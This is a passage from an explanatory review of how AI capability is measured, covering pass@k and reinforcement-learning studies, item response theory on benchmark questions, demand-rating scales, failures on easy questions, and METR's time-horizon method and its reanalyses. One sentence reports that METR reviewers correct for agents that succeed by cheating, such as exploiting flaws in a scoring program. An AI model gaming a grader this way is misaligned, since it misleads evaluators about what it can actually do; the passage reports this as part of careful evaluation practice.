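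These experiments counted a reply as correct if any final answer marked anywhere in it was correct. This rule raised the base model's scores on every benchmark, which suggests that part of the usual gain from reinforcement learning comes from learning to present answers in the expected form. The rule also gives a reply with several marked answers several chances to be correct.

### Attempts and searches

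An AI agent is limited by how many times it may use a tool within one attempt, as well as by how many attempts it gets. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, varied both, using *T* for the maximum number of tool uses per attempt. For example, to look up the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to find the director's name before searching for the nationality. An agent that can search only once cannot look up both, however many attempts it gets, although it may already know or guess the answer.

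They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions that require searching a small set of paragraphs. They then gave it 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five searches per attempt. These are the numbers of questions, out of 100 of each kind, that the model solved at least once:

| Kind of question | Before training | After training | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
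| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

The paper concludes that reinforcement learning "genuinely enlarges" what agents can do, at least when one search depends on another. In the mathematics row, which the researchers included as a control, three questions moved in each direction, with no net effect. Five gains against one loss could easily be chance, since a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. Across both kinds of search question, a split at least as uneven as the ten gains and two losses would occur about 4% of the time, which is some evidence of expansion.

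With only 64 attempts, a question that the base model never solved could still have a true success rate of up to 4.6%. The researchers also found that training shifted the model towards search strategies it already used, and mainly improved how it combined the information it found. This mechanism is at least as consistent with greater reliability as with a new ability.

### A little teaching near the boundary

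If a model never produces a right answer to a problem, a teacher can supply one. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this with very few examples. They first gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find the ones it solved rarely or never. They then chose 20 problems near the edge of what it could solve: ten that it solved only after about 32 attempts and ten that it just failed to solve in 256. They trained the model briefly on teacher-written solutions to these, continued with ordinary reinforcement learning, and ran the whole cycle three times.

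Across five models and three benchmarks, the new training raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. According to the study, base models failed all 256 attempts at a test problem in 538 cases, and the models solved 226 of these after the new training. But 350 cases were still unsolved in total, so the models must also have failed 38 problems that they could solve before.

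Five of the ten AIME scores for base models are suspiciously low. They range from 10% to 23%, which is no better than random guessing would achieve in 256 attempts. One of these models is DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues trusted to judge other models' solutions to AIME problems. In Cai and colleagues' test, it solved only 15% of MATH500 problems with one attempt at each. Most likely, its replies were cut off or the grader failed to recognize its answers. In that case, training may have taught the model to finish and present its solutions more than to find new ones.

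The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are more convincing, because its base scores on AIME were well above guessing. Its pass@256 rose from 46.7% to 60.0% on AIME 2024 and from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, a gain of seven problems out of 60. But the counts of unsolved problems are doubtful here too, because the study lists 86 for this base model while the published scores imply 53. The method seems promising, but the figure of 226 newly solved problems is not reliable.

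### Revealing an ability or adding one

Yue and colleagues interpret reinforcement learning as elicitation, which means bringing out what a model can already do, whether by prompts, tools, sampling or training. As evidence, they cite the pass@*k* curves and the probabilities that a base model assigns to solutions written by its trained version. On two AIME problems, these probabilities, averaged over the tokens, were about as high as those for the solutions that the base model was most likely to write.

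Perplexity, the measure used, is an average over tokens, so it can hide the one step that matters. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, and the base model would choose one crucial token only once in a million attempts. That token raises the solution's perplexity by only 1.4%. The solution's perplexity under the base model would therefore look ordinary, even though the model would almost never produce that solution.

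A model can also get each step of a solution right some of the time and still almost never complete the whole solution. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. Training that raises its step accuracy to 95% raises its success rate to 36%. These measurements are consistent with saying that training revealed an ability, because the model could already produce every step, or that it added one, because the model had almost never solved such a problem.

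Training on solutions from a stronger model more clearly extends what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and the trained version scored well above the base model at every *k* they plotted. Wu and colleagues trained the same base model in two ways on one set of problems. On Minerva, training on written solutions raised pass@256 from 63.2% to 66.9%, while reinforcement learning lowered it to 55.2%, even though reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy in a single attempt. Training can therefore extend a base model's boundary without making the network larger.

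Written solutions don't always help, however. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, training on expert examples reduced the number of dependent-search questions the model could solve from 77 to 73. The examples showed what to do, but the model learned to use search results better by practising with rewards.

Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and far less training than the largest companies can afford, so they don't show how much reinforcement learning can improve a frontier model. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained with more reinforcement learning would eventually overtake its base model.

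An argument that a model can't do something dangerous depends more on how much effort it takes to bring the ability out than on whether the ability was already there. If 60 written solutions and some further training can make a problem solvable, 256 failed attempts beforehand are weak evidence that the model can't solve it.

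## Question banks: difficulty estimated from the answers of many models

Pass@*k* doesn't use a difficulty scale, so it can't show how accuracy changes as problems get harder. Many benchmarks are collections of questions with no adjustable quantity, such as the number of disks or steps, that sets their difficulty. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, can still rank such questions by difficulty. It estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together, from a record of who answered what correctly.

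### From answers to a scale

In the two-parameter version of the theory, a test-taker with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, which sets how sharply the question separates weaker test-takers from stronger ones. Ability and difficulty share one scale. When θ equals *b*, the probability of a correct answer is 1/2, so a model's ability is its reasoning boundary at a 50% threshold, the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time.

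Suppose model A has an ability of 0 and model B an ability of 2. The formula gives these chances of success on three questions:

| Question | Difficulty *b* | Discrimination *a* | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 73% |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 12% | 88% |

In practice researchers see only the answers and must estimate the abilities, difficulties and discriminations from them. Suppose A solves only question 1 and B solves all three. With the values in the table, this record has a probability of about 20%. If we swap the two abilities, the probability drops to 0.13%, so the original values fit the record far better. Fitting software makes such comparisons for all the unknown values at once. It needs many more answers than this, because the best estimate for a model that solves every question, as B does here, is an infinite ability.

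The scale has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so researchers often set the average ability in the group to zero. An ability of 2 then means that a model is 2 units above the average of the models tested. If stronger models joined the group, that number would fall even though the model had not changed.

Questions that a model almost always or almost never solves reveal little about its ability. If two questions discriminate equally well, one with a 98% chance of success provides about one-thirteenth as much information as one with a 50% chance. Sourav and Balwani followed this reasoning when they set the difficulty of their logic problems separately for each model. Qwen3-14B's accuracy stayed above their 30–90% band at every level they tested, while Llama3-8B's fell below it on the harder levels.

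### When models disagree about what is hard

The theory assumes that a single ability determines success, so a stronger model should have a better chance on every question. This rules out the earlier logistic curve example, in which one model had the higher boundary at a 50% threshold and the other at 90%. Those models' curves had different slopes, but in this theory each question has one slope that applies to every model.

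The two-parameter version allows the order of difficulty to differ somewhat between models. In the table, question 3 is harder than question 2 for model A but easier for model B. The one-parameter version, or Rasch model, gives all questions the same discrimination, so the order is the same for every model.

Describing each model by a single ability can completely hide differences in their strengths. Suppose a test has equal numbers of arithmetic and history questions, and one model solves all the arithmetic questions and none of the history questions, while another does the reverse. The two models have the same score, and exactly one of them solves each question. The Rasch model therefore assigns equal abilities to both models and equal difficulties to all the questions, and predicts a 50% chance of success for each model on every question, although every outcome was certain.

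Real models differ in which problems are harder for them, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on River Crossing and Tower of Hanoi. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, sorted 89 mathematics problems into classes for each of two small models, such as solved at once, solved only with a larger token budget, or not solved at all. Only 42 of the 89 problems fell into the same class for both models.

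Among problems that Ministral-3 did not solve at once, the share it could solve from scratch rose from 0% to 79% as the token budget grew from 1,024 to 8,192. The share for Gemma-4 stayed at 10 to 12%. A difficulty estimated at one token budget may therefore be wrong at another.

Even for a single model, the order of difficulty depends on the prompt. *Measured or Real?* (2026) reports tests of 15 models on 2,365 easy science questions, with 32 combinations of wording, order of the answer options and number of worked examples. Difficulty estimates from a single combination had a reliability of at most 0.65 for any model, on a scale where 1 means perfectly repeatable. Averaging over all 32 raised the reliability to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than guessing.

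### A ranking from thousands of models

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) applied the Rasch model to six benchmarks, ranging from grade-school science to competition mathematics. It used answers from between 4,354 and 5,870 models per benchmark, taken from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. It then divided each benchmark's questions into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest.

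They had also tried versions with more parameters, but these gave strange results. The four-parameter version placed questions that no model could answer near the middle of the difficulty scale, because its extra parameters could account for the failures without a high difficulty score. The simpler version avoids this problem but does not account for guessing, although several of the benchmarks are multiple-choice.

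The ranking also held for two Qwen3 models that were not used to produce it. Their accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group of problems to the hardest. The ranking agreed much less with human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Most rank correlations were weaker than 0.3, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The number of steps had a correlation of 0.49 with estimated difficulty in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but −0.08 in MATH, a set of competition problems. This is partly because the leaderboard uses only the hardest of MATH's levels, and correlations tend to be weaker when all the problems are similarly hard.

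Kordi and colleagues conclude that what makes a question hard for models differs from what makes it hard for people. One third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. This question was in the hardest group, and three large models, including Llama 3 70B, got it wrong.

Some questions may be in that group for incidental reasons. One question is how many people a pollster must survey for a 95% confidence interval with a margin of error of 2.5%. The formula gives 1,536.6, so the right answer is 1,537, but 1,536 is also among the ten options. The same three models got it wrong, and we can't tell from the estimated difficulty whether they didn't know the statistics or just didn't round up. A question with a mistake in its answer key would also look extremely hard.

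The researchers then fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group of questions at a time and tested them on the other nine. Accuracy generally improved most on groups of similar difficulty. The gains shrank as the gap in difficulty widened, and in some cases the model did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, training on the easiest group helped with other easy questions but much less with the harder half. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest groups made a 14-billion-parameter model worse at easy questions. On the science questions, training had almost no effect, whatever the gap in difficulty.

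These results suggest that training can raise one part of an accuracy curve without moving the whole curve to the right, which a single boundary would not show. However, small training sets and cut-off answers could explain some of the weak transfer. A group contained 117 science questions, and a group from the smallest benchmark contained only about 76 questions. The tests also limited replies to 256 tokens, which is too short for many solutions to competition problems.

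### Is "hard" just another word for "often failed"?

Sorting questions by a model's own accuracy, as Yang and colleagues did with medical questions, guarantees that the model does badly on the ones labelled hard. Chance alone can then produce a convincing accuracy curve. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving every question in a bank, and a researcher sorts the questions by the results of four attempts at each. About 31% of the questions will have at least three successes and be labelled easy, and another 31% will have at most one and be labelled hard. The model's accuracy on those same attempts will be 80% in the easy group, 50% in the middle group and 20% in the hard group, but new attempts would give 50% in all three.

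Sorting problems by one set of attempts and scoring another removes this error, and the success rate on the first set can still be highly predictive of the second. Bulut studied 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems. He predicted whether each solution was right from the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem, without using the question or the reasoning. For 92% of the problems, he had only one other attempt to use.

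The prediction had an AUROC of 0.873. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the score is just whether the other attempt succeeded, 0.873 means that the other attempt succeeded about 75 percentage points more often when the predicted attempt was right than when it was wrong. On 64 graduate-level science questions, each attempted 256 times by Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC was 0.917.

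For a given model and prompt, then, a question's difficulty is fairly stable across attempts. But a pass rate does not show why the model fails. It predicts later attempts equally well whether the model lacks knowledge, runs out of tokens or misreads the wording.

Methods meant to detect errors from a model's internal states need to do better than this simple predictor. Bulut rebuilt one of them using 128 problems with many attempts at each. From the model's internal state after four tokens, it predicted success with an AUROC of 0.849 when attempts at different problems were pooled, but only 0.496, no better than chance, when attempts at the same problem were compared. The method had mostly detected which problem the model was working on. The same effect may explain much of the success of Zhang and colleagues' classifiers.

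Item response theory is less circular than sorting questions by one model's own results, because nearly all the evidence about each question's difficulty comes from other models. Its predictions can also be tested on new models, as in the check with Qwen3. It still can't estimate a new question's difficulty until enough models have answered it.

### Rating what a question demands

Another approach is to rate each question without looking at which models solve it. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) defines 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it combines. For example, ten easy additions scored as one question demand no more quantitative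 reasoning than one addition, but they give a model more chances to make a mistake.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on each of the 18 scales, following written descriptions of each level. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed well with the consensus ratings of five of the researchers. The team ran 15 language models on the questions and plotted each model's success rate against the level of each demand. At each level, they used only questions whose other demands were no higher, to limit the effect of those demands on the results. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time, so each model has 18 boundaries instead of one.

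These profiles help explain why scores differ so much across benchmarks meant to test reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales. It solved 90.5% of GSM8K, where typical questions have demands of 0 to 2 on those scales, but only 13.3% of a hard Olympiad set, where the demands are around 4 and sometimes 5. It scored 59.1% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and 61.8% on an easier Olympiad set. GPQA demands less reasoning than that set, but the model scored slightly lower on it because it also demands a lot of scientific knowledge.

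These boundaries also depend on the fitted curve. The researchers added an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and gave it half the total weight in the fit. They had few good questions at level 5 or above, so any ability estimate above 5 depends heavily on the curve's assumed shape.

It is also unclear how the levels relate to human ability. As a rule of thumb, the researchers assume that about one person in 10 can solve a level 2 question and one in 1,000 a level 4 question, but they did not calibrate this with test results. In the Sally–Anne test, a child has to say where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. The researchers suggest that this test may be at level 4 for understanding other minds, even though most children pass it by about age five.

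Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict which questions each model would solve, adding a rating of how easy the answer is to guess. Averaged over the 15 models, these predictions had an AUROC of 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text did about as well on familiar questions and reached 0.79 on new tasks, but on new benchmarks its predictions deteriorated much more than those based on the ratings.

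The predictions came from a random forest, which can combine the 19 ratings in almost any way, rather than from comparing each demand with the corresponding ability. The accuracy of the predictions therefore shows that the ratings contain useful information, but not that each model has a definite limit on each scale.

Unlike item response theory, this method gives a model the same abilities whichever other models researchers test. The results do depend on which model rates the questions. GPT-4o was both the rater and one of the 15 models tested, and its successes were the easiest to predict (AUROC 0.882). It may have given high ratings to questions that were hard for it. However, ratings by DeepSeek-V3 led to similarly good predictions across the models, so this bias probably explains little of the overall result.

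### Failures far below the boundary

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reported that models able to solve graduate-level problems still failed some elementary ones, though people often take a boundary to mean that a model solves everything easier. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested 18 newer models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

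The questions come in families of four closely related versions. To pass a family, a model has to be consistently right across both repeated attempts and versions. Test designers call these two kinds of consistency test-retest and parallel-forms reliability, and *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) applies this distinction to AI models.

The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, but on average they passed only 85.8% of the families. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes the best result, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra. When one success in four attempts was enough, all five models scored 100%. Their failures were therefore lapses on tasks they could do, and a high pass@*k* does not show such lapses.

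The errors must be concentrated in a minority of families, where the models are wrong perhaps one time in five. Each family has 16 answers, from four attempts at each of four versions. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right in only 61% of families, but the measured figure is 86%.

Kelly and colleagues selected for failure, so these scores don't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general. They built each family from a question that five earlier models, given four attempts each, had got wrong at least once. They also required that a failure on it would seem absurd to people. The filter still let in questions that models usually solve. If all five models were right 97% of the time on some question, there would be a 46% chance of at least one error in the 20 attempts.

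Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. A model that proves theorems but miscounts mugs is therefore mainly evidence against a single scale of ability. Its reasoning may far exceed what the task requires while its perception falls short.

Whether such failures count as "below the boundary" also depends on whether difficulty is judged by people or estimated from models' answers. People would rate counting mugs as very easy. Item response theory would assign a higher difficulty to questions that models often fail, as it did with the rolling ball. On such a scale, a typical model can't fail many easy questions, because any question that most models fail counts as hard. The claim that a model solves nearly everything below its boundary is then close to true by construction, so it gives little reassurance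 to someone who wants to give the model work that people find simple.

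## Software tasks timed on people: METR's 50% time horizon

Item response theory puts difficulty and ability on a scale with no unit, so an ability of 2 means little to anyone who doesn't know which models took the test. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR estimates the model succeeds half the time. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) called METR's chart of these horizons the most famous in AI and suggested that it might soon be obsolete.

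### From human times to a horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take a person from about a second to more than 20 hours. A program scores each result.

METR pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If nobody attempted a task, or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates its length. Such estimates make up 29% of the lengths in the current set of tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

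Each model works as an agent that can run commands and use tools over many steps, up to a limit on tokens and time. METR first adjusts this setup on a small separate set of tasks, to remove failures that have little to do with the model's ability. The model then attempts every task in the main set about six to eight times. Reviewers look for successes achieved by cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, and correct the scores.

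METR then fits a logistic curve to the model's results, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. The probability of success on a task of length *t* is

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *h*, the 50% time horizon, marks the midpoint of the curve, and β is the slope parameter. The horizon for any other success rate *q* is

$$h_q=h\left(\frac{1}{q}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% give a β of almost exactly 1. The odds of success are then *h*/*t*, so they halve when task length doubles. The curve predicts a success rate of 33% on two-hour tasks and 11% on eight-hour tasks.

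Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks. To keep large families from dominating the fit, METR weights each task by the inverse square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four standalone tasks.

Finally, METR computes a 95% confidence interval for the horizon by bootstrapping. It draws a new set of results from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, choosing task families first, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task. It then fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the interval is the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

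The interval therefore describes how much the estimate might have changed if METR had written different tasks of the same kind. It overstates the uncertainty in a comparison between two models that attempted the same tasks.

### What METR says the number means

METR warns against several misreadings of the time horizon on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long a model can work by itself. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

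METR times people who have never seen the project, so it compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. Someone who already knew the code would often need much less time, so a two-hour time horizon doesn't mean that a model can do whatever an experienced employee does in two hours.

A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks near its horizon, so not every two-hour task has a 50% chance of success for a model with a two-hour horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that knows which third its task belongs to can predict the result much better than it could from the horizon alone.

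METR restricts the word "task" to work that can't be split into independent pieces. By this definition, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. Adding up a long list of words, as in the running-sum experiments, wouldn't count as a long task, because several people could each add up part of the list.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the answer completely.

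### A larger set of tasks

In the original results, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. It changed 53 tasks, added 73 and removed 15, which raised the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

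The models had not changed, but many of their horizons did:

| Model | Original tasks | Revised tasks | 95% interval, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | 1.6–7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | 170–729 |

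The estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

METR also switched to different software for running the agents. On the original tasks, the switch alone changed GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 minutes to 164. Success rates fell by a statistically significant amount for GPT-4o and o3. METR attributes most of the overall revision to the tasks and to random variation between runs, but a horizon clearly depends on the model's tools and prompts as well as the model itself.

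### Sixty percent success and a 59-minute horizon

One published criticism of the method concerns Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours but had an estimated horizon of only 59 minutes. The critics argue that its failures on longer tasks lowered the whole curve.

The fitted curve predicts about 41% success in the middle of that range, so a measured rate of 60% would be almost 20 percentage points above the prediction.

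The explanation is only partly right, however. When a logistic curve fits a set of results as well as possible, the weighted differences between the measured and predicted success rates add up to zero. They also add up to zero after each is multiplied by the logarithm of the task's length.

If the model did better than the curve on tasks of one to two hours and worse only on longer ones, the first sum could still be zero, but the second could not, and a steeper curve would fit better. So there must be another mismatch, most likely failures on short tasks that the curve predicts the model should solve. METR found this in its plot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results, where the model sometimes failed tasks that should have been very easy. These failures keep the fitted curve from becoming steeper, while failures on long tasks lower it.

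The mismatch may also be partly due to chance. If 20 tasks fell in this range, a success rate of 60% would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, even with one clean result per task. METR's interval for the 59-minute estimate runs from 27 to 114 minutes, which includes the middle of the one-to-two-hour range.

The measured 60% is the better guide for anyone giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet a task of that length from the same collection. The fitted horizon uses the results at every length, so it depends less on the particular tasks in one range, but it can be wrong about any range where the real curve has a different shape from the fitted one.

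### When a model outgrows the tasks

METR can locate the point of 50% success only if it has tasks that the model usually fails, and those became scarce in early 2026. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. No task takes more than 30 hours, so the upper limit is more than twice the length of the longest task.

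Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the longest tasks are few and their lengths are often guesses. In January she had predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative because of this measurement, even though it was very uncertain.

In May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, and added a notice to its page saying that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five tasks were that long. If a model solved three of five tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that length could be from about 15% to 95%.

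Running the model more often on the same five tasks would help very little, because most of the information comes from the number of different tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of model-task pairs, all attempts had the same result, whereas METR's fitted success rates would predict about 60% if attempts were independent.

METR could give only a lower limit for Mythos Preview because, within the range of task lengths it could test, the model's accuracy had not fallen far enough to show where it would fail. Puzzle studies have the same problem when a model solves the largest puzzle tried, but researchers can then add another disk. A new 40-hour software task takes a lot of work to write and check, and someone has to spend about a week doing it to measure its length. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already noted that the tasks behind the original estimates had mostly taken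 people eight hours or less, and that rapid progress called for new ones.

### A better record and a shorter horizon

When few tasks lie near a model's horizon, the estimate depends more on the choice of curve and on the results for much shorter tasks. METR measured this dependence in a March 2026 note, mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time.

The note followed the discovery of a mistake in METR's fitting program. The program included regularization, a penalty that discourages large values of β, which made every curve a little too flat. This tended to lower the 50% horizon for weak models and raise it for strong ones. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

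Errors on easy tasks have a similar effect. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person only a few minutes. A steep curve would predict almost certain success on those tasks, and the fitting method heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. The fitted curve is therefore flatter and falls to 50% at a longer task length.

METR tested this by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The change improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Careless mistakes on easy tasks can therefore lengthen a model's 50% horizon.

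The note also tried several other reasonable analyses:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard curve, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| Tasks longer than 8 hours counted as 8 hours | About 10½ h |
| Same steepness for every model | About 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for errors in human times | 5 h 20 min |

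Every alternative here gives a shorter horizon than the standard one, but all of them lie within the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, the last only barely. METR also tested each kind of curve by fitting it without one family of tasks and then predicting the results on that family. The curve with the same steepness for every model predicted best, and it puts Opus 4.6's horizon about 30% below the official figure.

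The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from leaving out five public machine-learning research tasks from the RE-Bench collection. On one of them, the success rate rose from 0% for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6. On three others, it rose from between 25% and 50% to between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also especially good at this type of work, which involves improving a program's or model's performance on some measure. METR's explanation, that a handful of tasks can greatly change a horizon, seems the most likely.

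Human times are another large source of error. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Because of this error, many of the longest recorded times are probably too high, just as many of the top scorers on a noisy exam were probably lucky. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

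To estimate by how much, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. With the standard curve, this lowered the horizon for Opus 4.6 by roughly 25 to 40%. But the method is very imprecise. Doubling the noise left the horizon unchanged in some simulations and more than doubled it in others.

Other errors make the estimated horizons too short. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and the people who failed might have needed much longer to finish. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

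The trend is more stable than the horizons because multiplying all human times by the same factor multiplies every model's horizon by that factor. An error that grows with task length, however, would change the trend. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look too short relative to the others, and the newest models' horizons would be too low. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

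### From two minutes to thirty

METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that difficulty for models rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises.

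A small improvement in ability can therefore greatly extend the horizon in that range. Suppose 2-minute tasks have a difficulty of 5, 30-minute tasks 5.5, and 5-hour tasks 8. A model with an ability of 5 solves 50% of the 2-minute tasks and 38% of the 30-minute ones. If its ability rises to 5.5, it solves 62% and 50%. Its horizon is now 15 times as long, although both success rates have risen by only 12 percentage points. To extend the horizon a further 10 times, to 5 hours, its ability has to rise by 2.5, five times the first increase.

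GPT-4's horizon fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes in the January 2026 revision, the largest fall in the table. Both values are in the flat region, so a very small change in success rates could have caused it.

The statisticians propose two new ways to fit the data. Model 1 keeps METR's logistic form and the same steepness for all language models, but replaces the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that never falls. METR had earlier tried a separate flexible curve for each language model, without success. A shared curve works better, probably because it needs far less data.

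Model 2 is a version of item response theory in which human time predicts a task's difficulty, but two tasks of the same length can still differ in difficulty. Tasks in the same family tend to be similarly difficult, and repeated attempts at a task get less weight because their results usually agree.

Nguyen and Fithian fitted each method on four-fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. Both of their statistical models did better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy. The largest gains were for language models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some of the new estimates for these fall outside METR's original intervals. The methods give nearly the same curves for the strongest language models, so the re-analysis corrects the horizons of earlier models more than those of the latest ones.

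They also suggest publishing two diagnostic plots with every set of time horizons. The first plots each task's human time against its estimated difficulty for models, with a fitted curve. Human time is a poor guide to difficulty where the curve is flat or the points are widely scattered around it, but it is a good guide on METR's tasks as a whole. The second plot shows predicted success rates on tasks of seven fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, for models in order of release. Its lines for 4 and 15 minutes almost coincide, so a model whose horizon grows from 4 to 15 minutes has barely improved on tasks of any length.

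Model 2 also gives each language model an ability score that doesn't refer to time. Surprisingly, after rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely than Model 2's own time horizons do. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that METR's method may have been measuring general ability on these tasks and expressing it in minutes. In that case, the ranking and the trend can still be informative, but a horizon of "4 minutes" would be an ability score and wouldn't mean that the model succeeds half the time on 4-minute tasks.

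They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units. Every degree Celsius is the same amount of warming, but nobody has shown that every doubling of the time horizon is the same amount of progress. The flat region is an example where doublings represent different amounts of progress.

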